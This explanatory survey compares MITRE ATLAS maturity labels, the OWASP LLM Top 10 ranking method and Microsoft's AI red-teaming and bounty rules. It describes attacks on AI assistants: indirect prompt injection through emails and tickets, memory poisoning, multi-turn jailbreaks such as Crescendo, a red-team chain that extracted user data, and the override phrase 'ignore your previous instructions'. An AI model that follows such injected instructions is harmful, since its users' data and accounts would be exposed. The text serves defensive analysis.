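This helps an app developer who may never read a paper on neural network backdoors see several places to stop the attack. The developer could, for instance, make the model harder to extract or have the app check that nobody has altered it.

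However, the labels are easy to misread. An attacker would have to put altered apps on victims' phones, which is probably the hardest part of the attack. The researchers didn't try this step, yet it has the strongest label in the table. The label applies to the technique in general, and criminals have distributed malicious models in other ways. A reader who looks only at the labels could conclude that attackers have already carried out this step.

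### Three levels of evidence

MITRE added the labels, which it calls technique maturity, in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible** means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized** means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

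The ATLAS website now lets readers filter techniques by level. The next table counts the entries in version 2026.07 numbered up to AML.T0089, which include about three-quarters of all techniques.

| Level | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | 37 | 20 |
| Demonstrated | 35 | 35 |
| Feasible | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 76 | 66 |

Nearly half of these techniques are at the top level, but many of them are ordinary hacking. MITRE marks each technique with the platforms it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise". Fifteen of the 37 realized techniques have only the Enterprise mark, including phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting a flaw in a public website. They belong in ATLAS because attackers use them to reach AI systems, but they aren't evidence that criminals have taken up adversarial machine learning.

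The entry for crafting adversarial data is a better source of that evidence, because it covers the attacks that most academic papers study. ATLAS labels the technique as a whole realized, but only one of its five sub-techniques has that label. This is manual modification, in which someone changes an input by hand and tries again until it works. The other four, which are white-box optimization, black-box optimization, attacks transferred from a substitute model and backdoor triggers, are labeled demonstrated. These labels fit the view of Evtimov and colleagues that simple attacks are more likely than carefully computed ones. However, like ID.me's count of fraud attempts, they leave out any attack that nobody noticed.

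The same entry shows why readers need to open the sub-techniques. In this part of the catalogue, a technique's level is at least as high as that of its highest sub-technique, so one well-documented variant can raise the label of a whole group. Prompt injection is another example. The technique and its direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions, are both labelled realized, but the indirect form is labelled only demonstrated.

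This could mislead the bank whose assistant reads customers' emails. If its analysts filter for realized sub-techniques, they won't see indirect prompt injection, even though the assistant's design exposes it to that attack. The label may also be out of date or unusually strict. Unit 42 published its report on web pages with hidden instructions in March 2026, before MITRE last modified the entry in May, but people can disagree about whether planting such a page counts as a real incident.

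Another entry's rating doesn't match its description. MITRE created the sub-technique Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026 and rated it feasible, the level for academic results. But according to the description, criminals have carried out extensive campaigns of this kind, and the references include a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. MITRE may have chosen the lower rating because the definition of realized requires an attack on a system that uses AI, and these criminals deceived people. However, it rates ordinary phishing as realized, and that also deceives people. A reader who filtered out feasible techniques would miss deepfake fraud that has already cost companies millions.

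Overlapping entries can also have different levels. ATLAS rates Extract LLM System Prompt (obtaining the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot) as feasible, but it rates a sub-technique about discovering the same instructions as demonstrated. Counts of techniques by level, including those in the table above, are therefore approximate.

Even accurate labels cover evidence of very different strength. A technique counts as demonstrated whether a red team got into a company's live service with the same access as any customer or attacked a realistic copy with full knowledge of the model. One incident is enough to make a technique realized, even if it happened ten years ago, and a technique that criminals use every day has the same label. None of the levels includes a success rate, a cost to the attacker or an estimate of the damage. Cunningham and Dotter, who are introduced below,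 say the filter helps users prioritize, but it shows only what kind of evidence exists that a technique works.

Defenders who want stronger evidence can look at ATT&CK, which concentrates on behaviour analysts have observed in real intrusions. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for the October release of ATT&CK, announce new techniques that focus on AI or use it, and a record of a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attacker used AI as a tool. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew from 222 techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April to 227 in October, so the AI additions are probably few. That makes ATT&CK a poor guide to what might come next, which is a reason to keep a separate catalogue that requires less evidence.

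### How new entries arrive

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member organisations in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 contributors, including security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also five banks, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, Microsoft and Siemens. The project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases.

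People outside the project can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies through the ATLAS website. When someone uploads a case study file, the website checks it against a fixed format, according to the project documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. This check catches a missing field, but a person has to judge whether the attack happened as described and whether the chosen techniques fit.

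The first large set of techniques for AI agents came from Zenity, which sells security for such agents. Its researchers had already published the AI Agents Attack Matrix, a list based on their own work and other published research. In September 2025, MITRE and Zenity adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from it for ATLAS. One is poisoning an agent's memory so that an instruction from one conversation affects later ones. Another is using the agent's own tools to send data out, for example by email. In the July 2026 data, this second technique is labeled "realized" and the other 13 are labeled "demonstrated".

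Early in 2026, Zenity contributed to five more techniques. One, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to make an AI browser click a link or copy malicious code. Zenity's example is a hypothetical company whose browsing agent follows hidden instructions while researching suppliers. Another, AI Service API, is based on SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Attackers who use this technique hide their commands among legitimate traffic to an AI service and don't need to mislead any model. ATLAS therefore covers some attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI, and not every entry comes from adversarial machine learning.

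MITRE can also start from incidents instead of waiting for a submission. In February 2026, it published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps in each attack, and looked for chokepoints (the techniques that attackers rely on).

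Suppose one attacker sends an agent's owner a malicious link, another publishes a poisoned tool and a third hides instructions on a web page. If all three attacks then need the agent to run a command on the owner's computer, a defender can disrupt them all by restricting that step. Comparing attacks this way gives defenders a reason to focus on one technique over another, which a maturity label alone can't do. The method works best when investigators have several attacks, and a shared step in one product may not exist in another.

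Cunningham and Dotter also describe a way for a company to test how its own system responds to techniques in the catalogue. The project wrote scripts that carry out prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with a choice of models, and plans to connect the scripts to Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers.

### What an intelligence platform imports

MITRE publishes ATLAS on its website and as structured data, including a version in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. Platforms can import this data automatically, so analysts can attach an ATLAS technique to a report like any other technique. MISP, a widely used open-source platform for sharing threat information, has its own copy, called *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*.

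ThreatQuotient's *MITRE ATLAS CDF* describes how a commercial platform imports ATLAS data. One feed imports techniques as "attack patterns" and defences as "courses of action". Another imports case studies as reports, with linked records for incidents and techniques. The guide's sample case study describes an exercise in which Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt one of the company's own internal Azure services, and the imported data includes an incident called "2020 Microsoft Azure Service Disruption".

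The record is described as a red team exercise and its incident type is "research-finding", so an analyst who opens it will understand that it was a test. But someone who searches the platform for incidents involving AI, or charts the total for managers, could easily count Microsoft's test as an attack. The sample predates the maturity labels. MITRE's method depends on keeping the evidence attached to the technique, so the labels are useful to these analysts only if their platforms import and display them.

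### Delays, gaps and commercial interests

A catalogue that requires evidence will always be behind the newest attacks. MITRE describes ATLAS as based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The feasible level also allows for academic results, but only 15 of the 142 entries counted above are at that level, and many published attacks have no entry of their own.

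A technique can take years to get its own ATLAS entry. *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 paper, showed how to craft inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible. MITRE cites it in Resource-Intensive Queries, a sub-technique created in March 2026. ATLAS has had a broader entry for overloading AI systems since 2021, so only the more specific guidance was late. A vendor trying to block a new jailbreak this week can't wait for an entry, but a company deciding what to include in next year's security tests probably can.

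Chang and colleagues at Cisco object that ATLAS has limited coverage of agents, of the stages of an AI system's life, and of the harmful content that attacks can produce. In their December 2025 comparison of frameworks, they gave ATLAS a plain "no" for systems with multiple agents or tools. That was harsh, since MITRE had published the 14 agent techniques three months earlier, and several of them concern tools. The criticism is more convincing for systems in which many agents exchange messages and share memory, where an attack may pass from one agent to another. The disagreement about harmful content is mostly about scope. A catalogue of attackers' techniques doesn't need a category for every kind of offensive answer, though a company that runs a public chatbot will need to find those categories elsewhere.

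A more serious concern is that companies that sell related products contribute to ATLAS. Zenity helped write the agent techniques, and it tells security leaders that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming a "procurement signal", a sign that buyers use to judge vendors. Such a company benefits when the catalogue gives more space to the threats its product addresses, and it can more easily claim to cover those threats because it helped define them.

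There are some protections against this. Zenity's sources and its original matrix are public, and banks and other buyers of security products also contribute to ATLAS. The labels also help customers see that MITRE isn't claiming criminals use most of these techniques, since 13 of the first 14 agent techniques are at the demonstrated level. But the labels can't show which threats are missing because no company had a reason to submit them. Specialists in agent security are well placed to describe attacks on agents, but nobody has the same commercial incentive to document an attack that no product addresses.

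The consultancy Thoughtworks reports in its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary such as ATLAS often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It suggests using ATLAS for threat modelling, or working out how someone might attack a system before it goes into use. It placed ATLAS in its "Assess" category, for things worth exploring, not among those it recommends adopting.

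Companies can also end up treating a catalogue as a checklist. Zenity suggests that they measure their progress partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques they have matched to monitoring controls. In a case study of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, Sundar's research centre found that a defence with high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can still miss some of the ways attackers carry them out. Similarly, a company using ATLAS could mark prompt injection as covered because its filter blocks messages containing "ignore your previous instructions", even though the filter would let through the fake office policy that Nasr and colleagues used in their attack.

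## OWASP: let practitioners rank the risks, then check them against incidents

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), using the format of OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. Few companies have the staff to work through the more than 100 techniques in ATLAS, but most can deal with ten risks, and a ranking gives them a place to start. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by a company that sells testing for AI agents, points out that OWASP's documents have no legal force but auditors and corporate customers treat them as a baseline. A software company may therefore have to answer questions about all ten risks even if it would have chosen different ones.

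OWASP has several hundred practitioners vote on the risks because public records leave out much of what they see. A consultant who breaks into a client's chatbot usually can't publish the details, and an engineer who blocks an attack has little reason to report it. But practitioners also read the same headlines, and the fame of the Tay chatbot may explain why poisoning was the top worry in Microsoft's 2020 interviews. In 2026, OWASP began checking the vote against incident records.

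### Three editions and a second list

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP first drew up the list in 2023. The second edition, for 2025, came out in November 2024. The third, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, followed in early August 2026. The table gives each risk's rank in the three editions, under its 2026 name. A dash means the risk had no entry in that edition.

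| Risk | What can go wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | An input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | The model can do more than its job requires | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
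| Data and Model Poisoning | Corrupted data makes the model misbehave | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Heavy use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other material hidden from users | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws affect the search system that selects material for the model | – | 8 | 9 |
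| Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The 2023 list also included insecure plug-ins and model theft, which OWASP later merged into other categories. OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include many jailbreaks.

A rank shows only how urgent a risk is compared with the others. Improper Output Handling has fallen from second to tenth, although OWASP widened the entry in 2026. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe.

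OWASP rarely gives a newly published attack its own entry. In 2026, it put instructions hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to remove safety behaviour under Data and Model Poisoning. According to Respan, OWASP thought small new categories would fragment the list.

Research findings can still appear as examples within an entry. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese technology company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes one that OWASP credits partly to a 2025 finding by Invariant Labs. In this example, an attacker without access to a company's data plants text somewhere the company trusts, such as a support ticket. An employee's AI assistant reads the ticket and uses its own, greater access to copy the data out. In ATLAS, an attack like this could become a case study, with each step matched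 to a technique. The OWASP entry gives less detail but shows which broad problem the attack belongs to.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Invicti, which sells application security testing, explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the LLM list is for models used as components of an application, while the agent list is for models that act, using tools and keeping memories between sessions. A bank's email assistant would fall under the LLM list if it only drafted replies. If it could also send the replies and remember earlier conversations, the agent list would apply too. Many products are close to this line, and OWASP recommends reading both lists.

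The identifiers on the LLM list change with the ranking. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so a company that recorded the number without the year may now look up the wrong risk. Eric (2026) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese technology site, that the list's main page on OWASP's website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August.

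### How the vote and the incidents were weighted

For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read them and found that 6,639, about 86 per cent, had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter.

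OWASP calls all these records incidents. A vulnerability record, though, describes a flaw that a researcher may have reported before any attacker used it, whereas a record in a database of harms usually describes something that has already gone wrong. Counting them together loses the distinction that ATLAS's maturity labels are meant to preserve.

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of incident data to override the vote. They considered a one-quarter weight for the data enough to move an entry by a tier when the data and the vote are far apart.

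ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan all report these weights, but none of them gives the exact rule for combining the two rankings. The rule could change the order. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's position in the vote and its position in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but outside the top ten in the data, so the best score it could get, where lower is better, would be:

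0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Under simple averaging, a risk that came second in both the vote and the data would score 2 and take first place. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second, as the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. It would therefore have finished ahead of prompt injection unless both had ranked it fourth or lower, so OWASP probably didn't average positions. It may have combined scores of some kind, which would let a large lead in the vote outweigh a poor result in the data. Readers would need the rule and both rankings to work out how much the incidents changed the list.

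The web application list has more data behind it. Its current edition draws on contributed data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan. When testers know how many applications they examined, they can calculate what proportion has a particular flaw. The AI records can't provide such a rate, because they leave out systems in which nobody reported a problem. A category might have many records because the risk is severe, or because many companies use the kind of product it affects.

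### Wrong answers without an attacker

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the largest gap for any risk. It finished seventh, two places higher than in the previous edition. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical flaw that a programming assistant made up. An assistant that could also change live systems might do more damage by trying to fix the imaginary flaw.

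*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another company that sells software security tools, offers the explanation that practitioners think about attackers, but the most expensive failures on record involved no attacker. The claim about practitioners is plausible, since they work in security. The claim about expense goes further than the evidence, because OWASP's ranking is based on the number of records in each category, and a common failure can cost little.

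Some of the gap may also come from which databases were chosen. A database of AI harms will include many wrong answers, which need no attacker and are often easy for the person affected to spot. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data reflects what has caused harm. A team responsible for stopping attackers could reasonably rank misinformation low, but its company would still need someone to handle software that acts on wrong answers.

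### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document's explanation that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP concludes that the public incident count understates the risk.

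There is probably some truth in this. A blocked attack rarely produces a public record, and filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers. But the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that filters can't explain an absence of successful attacks by people who adapt. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers' methods are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, something other than detection must be keeping the count low. Strict limits on what assistants can do might be one reason, since an injection that succeeds but causes no harm may never be recorded in a database.

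The explanation also has to account for the other risks. Companies work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks high in both the incident data and the vote. OWASP would need to show that defences against injection work much better than defences against leaks. The reasoning also risks being circular. If a high count means that a risk is serious and a low count means that teams are preventing it, no count could justify lowering its rank.

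Another possibility is that few people carry out these attacks. Criminals may have easier ways to steal data, as Evtimov and colleagues argued about an earlier generation of attacks. But putting a sentence of instructions in an email takes almost no effort. Researchers have begun to measure hidden instructions on the web, although a count of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded.

Victims may also fail to notice an attack. A misled email assistant uses its normal permissions, so its log may look like ordinary work, and customers whose messages it forwards may never find out. A company that does discover the problem in its own online service can often fix it without publishing anything.

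Databases may also file prompt injections under other headings. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, risks that amplify an attack in the middle ring, and the final harm in the centre. The attack through a support ticket crosses all three: prompt injection lets the attacker in, excessive agency gives them access to the data, and the result is a disclosure of sensitive information. If the record describes only an assistant leaking customer data, a classifier will probably file it under disclosure. The databases could add to this problem, because vulnerability records are poorly suited to weaknesses in models.

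Different data would support each of these explanations.

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences work | Attackers try often, and succeed much more often against similar systems with weaker defences |
| Few people attack | Decoy assistants with weak defences receive few attempts |
| Victims don't notice | Investigators find unreported injections in a random sample of logs, or security teams miss test injections |
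| Databases use other headings | Reviewers find that injection caused many cases now filed under disclosure or excessive agency |

The last of these would be the easiest to check, because OWASP already has the records. Reviewers could label the cause and result of each incident separately in a random sample. Outsiders could try something similar with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries that links each one to both OWASP lists and to ATLAS. If the index's labels are reliable, they could look for incidents with a prompt injection technique from ATLAS but an OWASP category other than prompt injection.

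Checking whether defences work is harder. A company can count the messages its filter blocks, but many will be harmless messages or researchers' tests, and the count leaves out every attack the filter missed. Investigators would also need to compare systems that do similar work and attract similar attackers.

All four explanations could be partly right. For now, the low incident count is a poor reason to move prompt injection down the list. The case for ranking it first rests on practitioners' judgement and on experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues. Invicti tells its readers that low incident counts mean the defences are working, but the counts are poor evidence of that.

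### Limiting what a fooled model can do

OWASP's main advice in the 2026 edition is sound whichever explanation is correct. The advice, as quoted by Invicti, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The project's leaders instead want developers to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model.

The project's community saw the problem differently in 2023. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection then seemed comparable to SQL injection, which programmers can largely avoid if they take enough care. They do this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep the two apart. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every defence therefore makes an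 attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.

The entry on excessive agency lists three causes: unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions and too much autonomy. All three could apply to a bank's email assistant that can search every customer's messages and send replies without approval. A malicious email might cause it to collect other customers' account details and send them to the attacker. The bank could prevent this by limiting the assistant's access to the messages of the customer it is answering and having an employee send the replies. Ordinary code outside the model would enforce both limits, so no wording in an email could remove them.

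Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins and access, made a similar point to ReversingLabs. Nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to an input, he said, but developers can set firm rules about what it is allowed to do. If a fooled assistant can reach only one record instead of a whole database, the attack does far less damage. Some risk remains, because the malicious email could still lead the bank's assistant to put a false account number in a draft, and a busy employee might send it.

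Limits like these also make triage easier. A team that depends on a filter needs to hear about each new jailbreak, but a rule about whose messages an assistant can read works even against wording that nobody has published yet. A team with such limits can concentrate on research that describes ways around them. Invicti warns, for example, that an injection stored in an assistant's long-term memory can affect every later session that uses that memory, so the bank would have to restrict what the assistant remembers as well as what it reads.

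Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with the advice in principle but expects the industry to misread it. He thinks security teams will add more approval steps, even though nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent produces it afresh each time. An agent with little freedom also can't find and repair its own security gaps. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly, identify the cause and adapt to prevent a repeat.

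Maccherone is right that limits have drawbacks. An assistant that needs approval for every message saves less time, and employees who approve hundreds a day may stop reading them. But a system that learns from failures has to detect them first, and prompt injection may be hard to notice. It also cannot recover stolen data. Quick correction may be enough for a calendar mistake, but a bank has good reason to put firm limits on payments and access to customers' records.

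According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders say they can now support their advice with evidence instead of asking practitioners to take it on faith. The incident data supports ranking excessive agency higher, but it can't show how much harm tighter permissions would prevent without a comparison of similar systems with and without them. Long experience with other software is a stronger reason to tighten permissions. Mend.io notes that security teams have used restricted permissions, short-lived credentials and spending limits for 20 years. It adds that a company first has to find out which AI systems it has and what each can access, and that very few large companies have a reliable inventory.

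### Sponsors that sell protection against the listed risks

Security companies help pay for the project and help write the list. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. In the same press release, a Palo Alto Networks product executive said the company was proud to contribute to the Top 10. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. The project also runs a directory of AI security products.

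Companies also use the list in marketing. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list and notes that the company is a Gold Sponsor. Respan and Mend.io use their guides to promote their own products, and neither guide mentions a sponsorship.

Zenity's work on ATLAS raised a similar conflict of interest. A company that contributes to ATLAS can benefit by helping to get a technique into the catalogue, and people who vote on OWASP's list can also benefit by pushing a risk towards the top. The press release emphasises the size of the community, which has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, but ReversingLabs puts the number of practitioners who weighed in at hundreds. Scott Clinton, the project's chair, points to contributions from across the industry. Broad participation makes it harder for one company to control the result, but it offers less protection against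 an interest that many security companies share.

The incident data is a better safeguard, at least where it agrees with the vote. Companies that protect AI agents benefit from Excessive Agency's rise in the ranking. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, praised the ranking in the press release and said it showed businesses where to start. But the incident data also supported the change, so commercial interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

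Prompt injection's first-place ranking deserves more scrutiny because many vendors sell filters for it, and the vote kept it there despite the incident data. The vote may still be right, since Nasr and colleagues found good reason to worry about the same attacks. The project also advises customers not to rely on filters, although that advice may help companies that sell access controls, such as Hayes's employer. OWASP could address much of the concern by publishing the votes of security vendors' employees separately from those of their customers. If both groups put prompt injection first, the sponsors' interests would matter much less.

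## In-house red teams: test the attack on the product

A company with an AI product can test a published attack on it directly. Vendors, MITRE and OWASP have to judge attacks on behalf of many organisations, but an in-house red team knows what its own product can access, who uses it and which safeguards surround the model. For that team, a finding matters only if it leads to harm in the product, so the success rate in the paper and the attack's place on an industry list matter much less.

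The main argument for testing an attack on the product is that the same attack can do very different damage in different products. An injection would only spoil a draft if a bank's assistant had tight limits, but it could expose customers' records if the assistant had wider access. The bank can't learn which to expect from a paper that tests a model on its own.

### How Microsoft chooses what to test

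Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from them.

The team starts with a harm someone could suffer and works backwards to the attacks that might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from a list of attacks. To identify harms, the team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a model can do more damage when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

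These questions also help the team discard research that doesn't apply. For example, a small model may not understand base64, so testing it for jailbreaks that rely on base64 would probably waste time.

The team runs attacks from research papers using PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool. It includes PAIR and TAP, in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak aimed at another, and Crescendo, which works up to a forbidden request over several turns. A tester chooses an objective, combines these methods with stored prompts and encodings, and can have a model score the answers. Testers can also add methods that PyRIT lacks. Cisco's analysts also turn new attacks into plug-ins, but they use the output to train a filter, while Microsoft's team uses it to find out whether a product breaks.

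The team prioritizes attacks on the whole system and simple techniques, which it often finds as effective as gradient-based ones. In one operation, testers carried out an attack that testing the model alone would have mostly missed. They wrote prompt injections in a language rare in training data and used them to discover the system's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions. When they ran the script, it extracted private user data.

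### What the team records

For each attack, the team records the system, the actor it imitated, the techniques and procedure, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. It matches techniques to MITRE's ATLAS or ATT&CK where it can. The table shows two of the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

| | Image jailbreak | Video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text | An application that processes video with generative AI |
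| Actor | Adversarial user | Adversarial user |
| Techniques | Two from ATLAS: access through the model's interface, and prompt injection | Three from ATT&CK: scanning, exploiting a public application, and gaining extra privileges |
| Procedure | Write malicious instructions across an image and send it to the model | Upload a crafted video file and read what the service returns |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server fetch something on their behalf |
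| Impact | Illegal content | Access to internal resources |

In the first case, the model usually refused a harmful request typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. In the second case, the flaw was in the service's outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing component, rather than in the model. The developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and cutting it off from the network. A team that tested only attacks from machine learning papers wouldn't have found this flaw.

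The actor can also be an ordinary user. In another case, testers played a user in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. A threat intelligence team would have no attacker to track, but the company still needs to know if the chatbot responds badly. Red teams can therefore catch some of the harms that involve no attacker, which OWASP's voters ranked so low.

### How often an attack has to work

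A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single failed attempt shows very little, although a single success shows that an attack is possible. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack success rate is specific to one test session and may not be reproducible. The three researchers, who work in the Responsible AI Office of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, recommend repeated runs to estimate the rate.

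The number of runs matters a great deal for rare failures. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works once in 100 attempts has only about a 40 per cent chance of showing up in 50 tests. An attacker who sent the same email to 1,000 people could expect about ten successes. Automated tools such as PyRIT make it practical to run more tests, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on human experts to judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

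Srivastava and colleagues add that test prompts must suit the product. A bank's chatbot might refuse every request in a general collection of harmful prompts and still reveal account information it shouldn't. They propose separate success rates for prompts that fit the chatbot's subject and prompts that don't, and advise against comparing different applications by a single figure. A red team can therefore take the method from a paper but usually has to write its own prompts.

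### What counts as a vulnerability

A successful test doesn't automatically count as a security vulnerability. Microsoft's Security Response Center sorts reports about the company's products and rates their severity. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide to triaging security issues in Microsoft's machine learning systems. Microsoft (2023) later announced a severity classification for AI so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a flaw's impact in the same terms.

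In the version online in November 2024, Microsoft cites academic papers for nearly every class of attack but bases the severity rating on the consequences. A prompt injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops one level to important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

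Evasion attacks get the same three ratings. An altered picture that fools a classifier therefore counts as a content issue until somebody shows that it leads to stolen data or unauthorised actions. That makes sense for office software, but it wouldn't for a self-driving car, where misreading a road sign is dangerous in itself.

For attacks that extract information, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Copying a confidential model is rated critical, and reconstructing confidential training records is rated important. Working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which privacy researchers often study, is rated moderate at most. The attacker also has to be sufficiently confident in the result, so a statistical result slightly better than guessing wouldn't count.

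These ratings affect what engineers do next. In its rules for online services, Microsoft promises to prioritize issues rated important or critical. A finding outside the scale may get no security fix.

Extracting a chatbot's system prompt is one such finding. Microsoft puts it out of scope, whatever the prompt contains, while OWASP ranks Hidden Context Exposure eighth among the risks to LLM applications. According to TecnetOne, security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including injections that exposed its system prompt, and Microsoft replied that they didn't meet its criteria. By contrast, 0din, which rewards people for finding flaws in AI models, has separate categories for prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and rates injections from low to high.

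Microsoft's position is reasonable if the prompt holds only instructions about tone and format, but weaker if a developer has put a password or confidential business rules in it. OWASP's list also has to cover careless developers, whereas Microsoft can check its own prompts.

### What Microsoft and Google pay for

These rules affect how much outsiders can earn from bug bounties, which pay them for reporting flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot and pays between $100 and $30,000. Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the highest basic reward is $20,000, and bonuses can bring it to $30,000.

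| Finding | Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Google's AI bounty, before bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions send a victim's private data to an attacker | Up to $8,000 as "inference manipulation", or $12,000 if it qualifies as information disclosure | Up to $15,000 in the main products |
| Hidden instructions change a victim's account or data | Up to $8,000 as "inference manipulation" | Up to $20,000 in the main products |
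| A user's jailbreak produces forbidden text | No award | No award |
| A user's injection affects only that user | No award | No award |

Google seems to pay for the harm a prompt injection causes and nothing for the injection alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two indirect injections among Google's own examples of bugs that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

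Earlier, in 2023, Google had described the scope of its bug bounty program by type of attack, including prompt injection, training-data extraction and adversarial perturbation, according to Tech Newsday's *Google expands AI bug bounty program rewards* (2023). Even then, Google (2023) excluded harm that people could already do with other tools, such as getting a chatbot to give a dangerous answer that was available online.

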